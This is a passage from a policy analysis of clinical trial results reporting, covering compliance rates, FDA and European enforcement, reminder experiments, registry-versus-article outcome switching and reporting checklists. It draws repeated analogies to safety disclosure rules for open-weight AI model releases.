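The registry's format made this kind of box-ticking easy. Bruckner says sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators did not check the contents. ClinicalTrials.gov requires results in tables, which its staff review. The EMA intends to require structured numerical data but has not set a date.

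These 234 trials are an early sample. CTIS holds more than 8,400 phase 2 to phase 4 trials, and most are still running or ended recently, so the compliance rate could change considerably. Failures occurred under more than one national regulator. Spain was responsible for 52 of the 234 trials, more than any other country, and TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results* lists 11 of those with no results, nine with key data missing and six that were late. At most half of Spain's trials were fully compliant, much like the sample as a whole.

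### Companies and universities

Drug companies report more reliably than universities. On the older European register, commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of the trials whose results were due, and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. In the American study of 2020, industry sponsors' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside the US government, after adjustment for other differences between trials. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. The CTIS cohort was too small for a comparison.

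These counts do not fit well with how officials describe the problem, because they do not show which of the missing results were unfavourable, and sponsors with no commercial interest in the outcome were more likely to miss the deadline. When the FDA released its 2026 figure, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Companies do have a motive to suppress such results, and a 2014 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that researchers were more likely to publish studies with statistically significant results.

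DeVito and colleagues found that industry trials were more likely than others to report just before the deadline, but also more likely to stay unreported once they had missed it. Some companies that had the staff to report on time may have decided not to, while others may have gone out of business or dropped the product.

Poor administration is a more convincing explanation than secrecy for universities' failure to report results. The law holds the university responsible as sponsor, but in practice the work falls to the professor who led the trial or to an administrator, who may have moved or retired. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that many universities do not know their obligations or have no procedure to catch a missed deadline. Interviews with trial staff, cited by Califf and colleagues, also found that the main difficulty was confusion about what the rules required and how to submit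 results.

Sponsors' experience also seems to affect reporting. In Europe, results were reported for 77.9% of trials in the quarter whose sponsors ran the most trials, compared with 18.4% in the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest. American data show a similar gap, and both gaps remain after adjusting for whether the sponsor was a company. An organisation that reports dozens of trials can afford to employ someone to do it. Stanford University tried to copy that arrangement with a central office and regular compliance reports to department chairs. *2557 Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (Patton, Basaca and Brown, 2018) describes a dramatic improvement over 17 months.

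Open-weight developers vary at least as much. Alibaba or OpenAI could assign safety disclosure to a compliance team. A university group that publishes one model may not know about the duty, and the student who ran the tests may have left by the time anyone asks about them. A low compliance rate among such groups would be weak evidence that they were hiding something and better evidence that the rule was hard to find or the form was hard to fill in.

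### A public list of who owes results

All these counts relied on a list, made before the results came in, of which sponsors had to report results and when. Each entry on ClinicalTrials.gov names the sponsor, the type of product and the primary completion date, and the results are posted in the same place. Without such a list, researchers could only have asked sponsors about trials they happened to know of.

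The list also has to include the facts that decide whether the law applies. Before the Final Rule, the registry lacked some of the necessary fields, which is why Anderson and colleagues included so many exempt trials. ClinicalTrials.gov still does not publish whether a trial belongs to certain confidential applications to the FDA, and DeVito and colleagues excluded any trial whose status depended on that. Califf and colleagues, three of whom worked at the FDA, add that the agency reviews non-public information before deciding whether a trial is covered. An outsider's count is therefore strong evidence of breaches but not a legal finding on any one trial.

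The European register let sponsors enter their names as free text, so one company appeared as both GSK Ltd and GlaxoSmithKline Limited. Goldacre and colleagues merged such entries by hand.

Once the entries are good enough, repeating the count takes little work. In November 2026 the Bennett Institute's tracker was updating weekly, and one of its pages could list each overdue trial by sponsor and days overdue. According to its website, the institute does this because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. A university that wants to comply can use the list to find trials it has forgotten.

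Deadlines would be easier to check for open-weight models than for trials if disclosure were due on release day, because the hosting platform's public record would show when the developer uploaded the weights. Knowing who owes a disclosure would be harder. If a law applied only above a certain amount of training compute or company revenue, outsiders could not identify the covered models from the upload alone, and many developers do not publish their compute. Each release would need a public entry that stated whether the duty applied, named the responsible company and recorded any exemption it claimed. Otherwise researchers would have to estimate how many releases the law covered, as Anderson and colleagues did for trials.

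### Trials outside the law

Compliance rates count only trials that the law covers, and most registered studies are not covered. A preliminary FDA analysis found that fewer than 15% of the studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be legally required to register and report. Many of the rest were observational studies or phase 1 trials, but some tested treatments that doctors use.

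Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, all with primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017. Only 92 of the trials, about 8%, were legally required to report results, and only two of those were both overdue and the responsibility of a California university. Yet nearly a fifth of the 1,091 trials had no results in the registry, a journal or a conference abstract five years after completion.

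In *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021) found 1,634 trials that should have had results under the World Health Organization's 12-month standard, which is not law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 26 and late for 140, leaving 1,468 (89.8%) with no results on that registry. The researchers counted only four trials that broke American law, but they think the true number is higher because their tracker did not reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the reporting duty to older trials. They also could not tell how many of the trials had results on the European register, where the same universities had made strong progress.

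European law has a similar gap. Its reporting duty covers trials of medicines, and Health Action International (2022) found no legal requirement to publish the results of other clinical trials. A company that tests a pill must give the public two summaries of the results within a year, but a surgeon who tests a new operation for the same condition may not have to report any.

A disclosure law that covered only the largest AI developers could likewise have full compliance even if the makers of modified copies of their models published nothing. A regulator could publish the number of models the law doesn't cover alongside the compliance rate, so that readers know how much of the field the rate describes.

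## What happened when rules or enforcement changed

Several researchers have compared what sponsors did before and after a rule appeared or a regulator began to enforce it. A compliance rate from a single year can't show whether a rule made a difference, because sponsors might have reported just as often without it. Other things usually changed in the same years as the rule or its enforcement, so they could also explain any difference the researchers found.

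### The journal editors' rule of 2005

Sponsors registered more clinical trials after medical journal editors began to refuse unregistered ones in 2005. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites four papers that describe the rise. The timing suggests that the editors' policy caused it, because American law required registration of only a small number of trials until 2007. However, the 2004 fraud suit over Paxil had drawn attention to hidden results, which may have led some companies to register trials even without the policy.

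The rule influenced sponsors before they knew their results. A company starting a trial couldn't tell whether it would later want to publish, so registering was the safe choice, but one that never meant to publish lost nothing by staying off the registry. Journals followed the rule voluntarily, and some kept publishing unregistered trials. Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015) say in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* that registration grew less than officials had expected, and they blame the lack of penalties.

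The editors asked only for registration. A sponsor could enter its plan, finish the trial and never report what it found.

### Drug-approval trials before and after the 2007 law

Zou and colleagues studied the 142 trials that supported the FDA's approval of 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions between 2005 and 2014. The 2007 law covered 41 of the trials, and the other 101 came too early. The researchers looked for each trial's registry entry and journal article, then compared the article's conclusion with the FDA reviewers' conclusion.

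| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Results posted on the registry | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Positive trials published accurately | 72 of 72 | 35 of 35 |
| Non-positive trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

One of the misleading articles was about Savella, a fibromyalgia drug. The investigators wrote that both doses significantly improved pain. The FDA's reviewers found that the result depended on patients' overall ratings and that the trial had not shown an effect on pain alone.

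The rise in posted results from 10% to 100% exaggerates how much sponsors' willingness to disclose changed. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* (Kirillova, 2012) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov had no results database until 2008. Sponsors of the earlier trials could therefore have posted results only retrospectively. Registration had been possible since 2000, so its rise from 64% to 100% is a fairer measure.

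The change in journal articles matters most to doctors, but it is based on only six non-positive trials after the law, so one or two unpublished trials would have changed the result. The sample also leaves out drugs that the FDA never approved, whose trials are more likely to have failed. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that academic campaigning and the editors' rule may have contributed, although they doubt the editors' rule affected results posting or publication.

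Marin dos Santos and Atallah compared trials that had a legal duty to report results with trials that did not, which helps to separate the law's effect from the general trend. They examined trials of five best-selling antibody drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 6 of the 44 trials completed between 2002 and 2006 (14%). Among trials completed between 2008 and 2012, sponsors had posted results for 31 of the 87 outside the reporting duty (36%) and 40 of the 57 under it (70%).

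Reporting therefore rose even where the law did not require it, and it rose much more where the law did. The gap of about 35 percentage points between the two later groups is only a rough estimate of how much the legal requirement added, because the law covers trials with a link to the United States, and those may have differed in other ways, such as who ran them.

### Why sponsors that need approval behave differently

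Companies paid for all 142 trials in Zou and colleagues' sample and needed the FDA's permission to sell the drugs. By the time of approval, a company has usually given the FDA far more data than the registry requires, and the FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves, so leaving the results off the registry would hide little. The law also prohibits a company from knowingly giving the FDA a false certification about its registry duties.

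Results for these trials were due within 30 days of approval. Sponsors reported results for all 41 trials, but 9 (22%) were late.

In January 2012, Kirillova selected completed trials that met criteria associated with a duty to report results. Companies had posted results for 39% of their trials, universities and research institutes for 10%, and government bodies for 6%. She attributes the companies' higher rate to their larger share of new drug applications. A professor who tests an old drug for a new purpose may need nothing further from the FDA once the trial ends. Open-weight developers are closer to the professor's position than to the companies', because they need no licence to release a model.

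### Large heart trials and the fall in positive results

Registration might also change what researchers conclude. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

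Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers had more freedom to choose which results to emphasise. A heart trial may measure blood pressure, strokes, heart attacks and deaths, and a team that has not named its main outcome can pick whichever came out best. Seven of the 30 earlier articles named no main outcome, while all 25 later ones named one. In 12 of the later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those teams had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, the share of positive trials might have stayed near its old level.

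Several other explanations fit the data poorly:

- Tougher comparisons don't account for the fall, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.
- Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common.
- Better-run trials give more precise estimates and should detect real benefits more easily.
- Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so a change in how many they hid is unlikely to matter much.

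A shortage of effective new treatments is harder to rule out. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, and better routine care would have left less room for an additional drug to help. Low success rates are common in very large trials generally. Of the 120 covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

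The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their teams can't have registered them there at the outset. Thirteen appeared before the editors' rule took effect in 2005, and 12 of those found no benefit, so the fall began before most journals required registration. Registration may still have contributed, since registering partway through a trial can restrain what its authors claim at the end, but this study can't separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000.

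### The FDA's enforcement record

The FDA enforces the reporting law in steps. Staff first warn the sponsor, in a preliminary notice (or pre-notice), that the agency will check the trial again after 30 days. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. After another 30 days it can seek a fine.

By April 2026, the FDA had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026). In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026).

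The FDA appears never to have fined anyone under this law. It said that it had not pursued a fine against any party as of December 2023. In July 2026, almost nineteen years after Congress authorised the fines, the penalty column in the agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of formal notices was still blank for all eight recipients.

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, more than the agency had sent in its entire history, and to fine sponsors that ignored formal notices. The FDA (2024) refused both requests, saying that the law leaves enforcement to its discretion and that it prefers voluntary compliance.

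The FDA also gave practical reasons. No software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential files by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the breach, and the sponsor has a right to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal to a departmental board, and the sponsor can then go to federal court. The same staff budget also pays for other compliance work, such as reviewing inspection reports.

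If a public entry stated whether the duty applied to each model release, an AI regulator could skip much of that checking, but it would still face hearings and appeals.

### What the letters achieved

The FDA's letters seem to work when it sends them. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information requests to obtain all 58 pre-notices issued between 2013 and April 2021. Fifty-seven concerned missing results, and by August 2021 more than 90% of those recipients had reported the missing information, in a median of about three weeks. The first three sponsors to get a formal notice all reported within a month.

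In December 2023, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a similar success rate for more than 100 pre-notices. He said in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that all five formal notices issued by then had also led to a resolution.

Neither count has a comparison group, and the FDA chose whom to write to. Some recipients might have reported soon anyway. Still, the speed of the responses suggests that many sponsors already had the results and needed only a reminder. Wicks and Clissold, like the researchers who studied universities, mostly blame poor administration for the delays.

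The pre-notices also mention daily fines and possible prosecution. Their success therefore doesn't prove that a regulator can do without penalties, because the threat of penalties may account for some of it. That threat may become less effective as sponsors learn that nobody pays the fines.

The main weakness was that too few letters were sent. Almost 3,000 trials covered by the law lacked results in 2021, according to Ramachandran and colleagues. None of the 58 pre-notices went to a federal agency, even though the NIH was responsible for many overdue trials.

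On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent a milder message on a much larger scale, asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply for more than 3,000 trials before it considered a pre-notice or other action. There appears to be no published count of how many then posted results.

Such a count would be hard to interpret. Some recipients may already have submitted results that had not cleared the registry's quality control, so results that appeared later would not necessarily be a response to the message. The FDA's estimate that 29.6% of covered studies lacked results is also a poor baseline. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined.

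### Experiments with reminders

Randomised evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which randomly chosen sponsors received an email reminder. After six months, results were available for 24% of trials whose sponsors received the reminder and 14% of trials whose sponsors did not.

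An increase of ten percentage points is worthwhile for the effort of sending an email, but it is far below the 90% response rate to the FDA's pre-notices. The sender's authority probably explains some of the difference. The FDA also checks each case before writing, so its letters may reach sponsors who are easier to persuade.

An experiment by Franzen and colleagues had almost no effect on reporting. In 2022 they sent 92 investigators at the Charité hospital in Berlin individual report cards on 155 trials. The cards showed whether each trial was registered on time, had posted results and had an openly available article, and explained how to fix what was missing. Most of the investigators who answered a survey liked the materials. Within a year, six trials had gained a registry link to their published article, and only one had newly posted results.

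The study had no control group, and the trials had ended at least four years earlier. Investigators also mentioned institutional hurdles. The cards listed what was missing but included no deadline or consequence, which may be why so few people acted.

### European regulators start writing to sponsors

In early 2018, the European Medicines Agency began emailing sponsors whose trial results were overdue on the older European register. Sponsors had by then reported results for just under half of the trials due, and regulators generally had no legal power to fine them. By July 2022 the reporting rate was 83.6%, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*.

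This is a large improvement, but sponsors faced other pressure besides the emails. Goldacre and colleagues published their count in 2018, and a public website, the EU Trials Tracker, showed how well each institution complied. Late sponsors also had four more years to catch up.

National regulators got similar responses when they contacted sponsors. Belgium's regulator contacted the sponsors of 577 unreported trials, and results followed for 258 (45%). Denmark's regulator pressed the sponsors of about 300 trials, and about 230 then had results. The regulators in France, Italy and Spain appeared to be doing little or nothing, and 12 of the 15 large sponsors with very weak reporting records were in Italy and France. These countries may have had weaker reporting to begin with, so the contrast only suggests that pressure from regulators improved reporting.

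Some European countries have since made fines possible, up to €25,000 in Germany and €250,000 in Belgium. But RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* lists Sweden among the inactive countries, although it had passed the necessary legislation. Regulators told campaigners that their fining procedures were complex and slow. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that fines remain rare, and that only 21% of French public-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69% of private ones.

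The European Medicines Agency is now returning to reminders for CTIS, its new registry. In July 2026 it said it had added direct emails to the registry's existing alerts, built tools for tracking late results by country, and revised its instructions for sponsors. It also planned a publicity campaign, which may reuse methods that raised reporting on the older registry. It is too early to measure the effect.

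### Public rankings and withheld grants

UAEM has also tried to embarrass universities into complying. It published a report on universities' compliance in 2019, contacted them about their missing results, and found in a 2021 report that major research centres had improved. The direct contact may explain the improvement as well as the publicity does, and UAEM was measuring the success of its own campaign. Still, Ramachandran and colleagues reported in 2021 that only 17 of the 40 largest American research universities, by number of covered trials, had complied fully.

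Funders could have strong influence over universities, which need their next grant. A funder might hold back the last payment until the results are on the registry, which would give the professor a reason to post them. The NIH has the authority to withhold money from grantees that break the reporting law, but Ramachandran and colleagues found that it had historically declined to do so. The NIH's first public step against a specific trial was to mark its registry entry as a violation, after the FDA had issued a formal notice.

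Limited evidence suggests that public funding can help. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, who directed the FDA's drug centre, writes that reporting improved after the Final Rule took effect in 2017, particularly in NIH-funded studies. Tidmarsh also co-authored the study behind this claim. Grant conditions may have contributed, but so may the clearer law, and the improvement does not show what would happen if a funder stopped paying.

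### Ranking the levers

The table ranks the levers by how strong the evidence is, which is different from how large their effects might be.

| Lever | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct reminders | A randomised trial, with results for 24% against 14% | Modest effect when tested by experiment |
| 2. Gatekeeping | Full reporting for 41 drug-approval trials | The new law and the need for approval acted together |
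| 3. Public ranking | Universities improved between two reports | Campaigners also contacted them directly |
| 4. Withheld funding | Better reporting in NIH-funded studies after 2017 | The NIH was not known for withholding money |
| 5. Fines | No fine to study in the United States | The threat may have strengthened the FDA's letters |

Gatekeeping ranks second only because no experiment has tested it. It appears to have the largest effect, and the editors' rule suggests it can work without a statute. Fines rank last because they are untested. The American record therefore can't show whether a regulator that regularly imposed them would do better.

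The timing of open-weight releases is a reason to prefer gatekeeping to reminders, although the evidence for gatekeeping is weaker. Regulators sent most of these reminders after a deadline had passed, which would be too late for a model release, and a regulator may not know the release date early enough to send one beforehand. A hosting platform could ask for the disclosure before making the upload public.

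## Whether published results match the registered plan

A hosting platform can check in seconds whether a developer has filed a safety disclosure, but checking whether the disclosure is accurate or useful to readers takes much longer.

Many entries in trial registries count as having posted results but are hard to use. Dechartres, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 2,823 completed randomised trials with posted results. Half had no estimate of the treatment's effect and no p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. Where sponsors had posted these statistics, 60% of the results were significant (a p-value below 0.05). The researchers could calculate the missing p-values for 929 of the other trials, and only 37% of those were significant.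 Sponsors seem to have left the statistics out more often when the result was not significant.

Inconsistent formats also make trials harder to combine. Cahan and Anand (2017), in *Second thoughts on the final rule*, found participants' ages in 178 different formats on ClinicalTrials.gov, which anyone combining trials has to match by hand.

Even a complete, tidy entry doesn't guarantee that the published article follows the plan. To find out, researchers have to compare the two documents.

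### Comparing a registry entry with an article

Most trials measure many outcomes. Researchers name the most important one in advance as the primary outcome, and the others are secondary outcomes. Hopewell and colleagues say researchers should use the primary outcome to calculate how many patients they need.

Suppose a company tests a sleeping pill on 200 people, half of whom get a placebo. Before enrolling anyone, it registers one primary outcome, the time people take to fall asleep after 12 weeks, and 12 secondary outcomes. The pill fails on the primary outcome. The pill group takes 31 minutes on average and the placebo group takes 33, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.60). The result looks better for one secondary outcome, daytime alertness, which the pill group rates at 6.1 out of 10 after four weeks and the placebo group at 5.4 (p = 0.03). The company publishes an article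 that presents alertness as the primary outcome and leaves out the time to fall asleep.

Every number in the article is true. A reader can find the problem only by listing the registered outcomes and looking for each one.

| In the registry | In the article | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fall asleep, week 12 (primary) | Missing | Primary outcome omitted |
| Daytime alertness, week 4 (secondary) | Primary outcome | Secondary outcome promoted |
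| Eleven other secondary outcomes | Six of the eleven | Five secondary outcomes omitted |
| Missing | Morning mood, week 12 | New outcome added |

The switch misleads readers because the company had thirteen chances to find a significant result. If the pill does nothing, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so thirteen independent tests have a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of producing at least one. Half of all false positives would make the pill look harmful, and the company would be unlikely to advertise those. The chance of at least one false positive in the pill's favour is 28% (1 − 0.975¹³), compared with 2.5% for the registered primary outcome alone.

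Real outcomes are correlated, since people who fall asleep faster probably also feel more alert, and this correlation lowers the 28%. Measuring each outcome at several points in time raises the figure again.

### How often outcomes change

*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) covers 323 trials published in leading journals. Only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, and 89 had no registration. Among the 147, 46 (31%) had discrepancies between the registered and published primary outcomes. The researchers could tell what kind of result the change favoured in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant one.

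Later work confirms that outcomes often change, but gives weaker evidence that the changes favour significant results. The meta-analysis *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools data on 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimates that 29% to 37% have a primary outcome discrepancy. Only 4% to 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy disclose it. An estimated 49% to 66% of discrepancies favour significant results. One might expect roughly half if changes had nothing to do with the results, so the earlier figure of 19 out of 23 probably overstates how often researchers switch outcomes to get significant results.

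### The COMPare project

Most of these researchers counted discrepancies long after publication. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to get discrepancies corrected as the articles came out. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, which allows researchers to change their outcomes if they say so in the article.

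For each trial, the team looked for a public protocol (the full study plan) dated before the trial began. If there was none, they used the last registry version from before the trial began. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, and counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

The trials had 97 planned primary outcomes, and 76% of them were correctly reported as primary outcomes in the articles. Thirteen trials had at least one planned primary outcome missing altogether. Only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes were reported, and researchers added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

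The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials (87%) with undeclared discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven of theirs online, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. Only one of the 58 trials got a formal correction to its outcomes.

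The editors' replies partly explain why. Editors at both journals that rejected every letter said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, although the 67 articles included an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones. The *New England Journal* editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. The *Annals* editors preferred protocols to registry entries, but none of the journal's five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol.

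The 87% figure is weak evidence of how many articles reached a wrong conclusion, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. COMPare is better evidence of how well journals enforce their standards. Medical journals made registration common by refusing unregistered trials, and an editor can check registration with one quick look-up. Checking that an article matches its plan takes hours, and these journals didn't reliably do it even though they had publicly endorsed that standard. A hosting platform might likewise endorse a standard for safety disclosures without reliably applying it.

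### Discrepancies that change a conclusion

High discrepancy rates often include trivial mismatches as well as serious changes to the registered plan. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined 94 phase III (large, late-stage) trials published in high-impact journals in 2016 and early 2017, and found at least one discrepancy between registry and article in 74% of them.

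That figure isn't directly comparable with Mathieu and colleagues' 31%, because Talebi and colleagues compared the results posted on the registry with those in the article and did not check either against the original plan. They also counted figures that they couldn't compare because the formats differed, as when one source listed serious side effects by type and the other gave only a total. Only one trial had a different primary outcome in the registry and the article, and another 19 had different results for the same primary outcome.

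Many of the differences were small, such as a slightly different average age, and might come from a late update to one of the two sources. These small differences would rarely affect a doctor's decision. The numbers for serious side effects conflicted in 24 trials, which is more worrying because a reader can't tell which set is right.

Replacing a primary outcome can change a trial from mainly a test of safety to mainly a test of benefit. The 2023 meta-analysis describes a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor where this happened. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, but the primary outcome in the published article was the improvement in hand tremor.

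Some evidence links such changes to more favorable results. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found that 130 of 389 trials had changed a primary outcome. Those trials reported effects 16% larger on average, measured by odds ratios, than trials that kept to their plans. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other signs of weak methods, but it shrank to 4%, well within the range of chance, when they excluded trials with more than two treatment groups. The size of the distortion is therefore quite uncertain.

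In the newest study, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) compared the earliest and latest registry versions of 54 trials and sorted the changes by impact. In 26 trials (48%), researchers had made a high-impact change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or substantially redefining it. Another 25 had only moderate changes, such as a more detailed definition or a new secondary outcome. Of the 51 trials with either kind of change, 46 had no explanation in the registry or the article.

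Sorting changes this way takes judgement, and the two reviewers agreed on the impact category for 74% of trials before they discussed the rest. High-impact changes were less common in industry-funded trials (27%) than in others (66%). Forbes and colleagues suggest this is because companies have stricter procedures for amending a plan and expect regulators to inspect their trials more closely.

### Vague plans and good reasons to change them

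In a companion paper also titled *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed replies from 20 research teams whose trials COMPare had criticised. Some teams said that registries lacked room for enough detail, or that their entries had only small omissions. Others referred to a fuller protocol that readers couldn't see. Editors at *Annals* added that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice.

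The last objection is reasonable. Holding researchers to a bad measure would waste a trial, and some changes respond to events such as the Covid-19 pandemic. But researchers can disclose the changes they make. *Unrestricted Versus Restricted Anterior Knee Displacement During Bodyweight Squat Training* explains that the researchers registered three primary outcomes and decided at the analysis stage to keep only one. It also labels three unregistered measures as exploratory. Readers can then trust the results less without having to check the paper against its registration.

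An explanation for changing the plan is more useful when it gives the date of the change. The protocol *Control effect of dual-mechanism myopia control lenses on myopia* records an amendment on 1 August 2026, about six months after the first participant enrolled. It also includes a statement that nobody had reviewed outcome data before the amendment, though outsiders have to trust the researchers on this.

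Three of the teams that answered COMPare said, wrongly, that they should have updated the registry to match their articles. That would have removed the visible discrepancy but left the switch undisclosed. Researchers do make such edits. In Forbes and colleagues' sample, they made the changes after the main data collection ended in 31 of the 51 trials, and after publication in another 19. Some were probably just adding detail when they posted results.

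Checking an article against only the latest registry version misses these edits. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* used the final version and found that primary outcomes differed in only 8 of 45 trials. A registry therefore needs to keep every version and its date, as ClinicalTrials.gov does.

A registered plan that only names an outcome leaves researchers plenty of room to choose its definition later. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding, which produced p-values from below 0.001 to 0.89. A researcher who had registered only "bleeding" could have published any of the eight results without obviously departing from the plan.

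### Who makes the comparison

A prior plan restrains researchers only if it is specific and dated, and if somebody compares it with the results. Giving reviewers the plan may not be enough. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving peer reviewers the registry information would reduce discrepancies. The trial covered manuscripts submitted to 13 high-impact medical journals. The researchers found no evidence of an improvement, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The feasibility study *Discrepancy review* instead assigned one peer reviewer specifically to look for discrepancies.

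For an open-weight developer, the equivalent of registration would be depositing a dated plan before the final safety tests. The plan would name the model version, the tests, the tampering methods and the score at which the developer would delay the release. Someone outside the company would compare it with the release-day report and list every test the developer had dropped, added or changed. The multiple-outcomes problem also applies to safety tests, except that the developer hopes to find no danger. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test, a developer that ran 13 independent versions would have a 49% chance of getting at least one reassuring score to publish.

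The STREAM checklist already covers whether the developer set such a threshold in advance, but without a dated deposit, outsiders cannot verify a developer's claim that it did.

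## Randomised trials of reporting checklists

The five journals in the COMPare project had endorsed CONSORT, yet they published articles that left out planned outcomes without disclosing this. Researchers have run randomised trials of other steps journals could take, from emailing authors a checklist to having an expert check each paper against one.

### What CONSORT and ARRIVE require

The current version of CONSORT replaced one from 2010. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the wording of its items. Three of them show the level of detail:

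- **Changes to the trial (item 10).** Authors list important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned, and give the reasons.
- **Outcomes (item 14).** For each planned outcome, authors state what they measured (such as systolic blood pressure), how they expressed it (such as the change since the start), how they summarised it for the group, and when they measured it.
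- **Concealed allocation (item 18).** Authors explain how they stopped anyone from finding out a patient's treatment group before assigning it, for example with sealed, opaque envelopes.

A group convened by a British centre for reducing animal use in research published ARRIVE in 2010. Its items include how researchers chose the number of animals, whether they assigned animals to groups at random, and how they housed and fed them. The trial described below used this first version, which has 20 items. Its successor, ARRIVE 2.0, gives priority to an "Essential 10". These include sample size, randomisation, exclusions and blinding (keeping people unaware of which group an animal or patient is in), according to *Beyond depression and anxiety*, a review that used the ten items to score studies.

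Both checklists cover only reporting, so a team that did not use blinding can satisfy the blinding item by saying so.

### Journals that endorse a checklist

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which reports in journals that endorse CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. They add that this cannot prove endorsement was the cause. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors or attract more experienced authors.

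The association between journal endorsement and complete reporting is weaker for other guidelines. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* examined papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia published in 2015, and found no significant difference in fully reported items between journals that supported ARRIVE and those that did not. A review of nine other reporting guidelines, summarised in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, was inconclusive.

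Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing different journals, because chance decides which papers get the checklist.

### Asking authors to fill in a checklist

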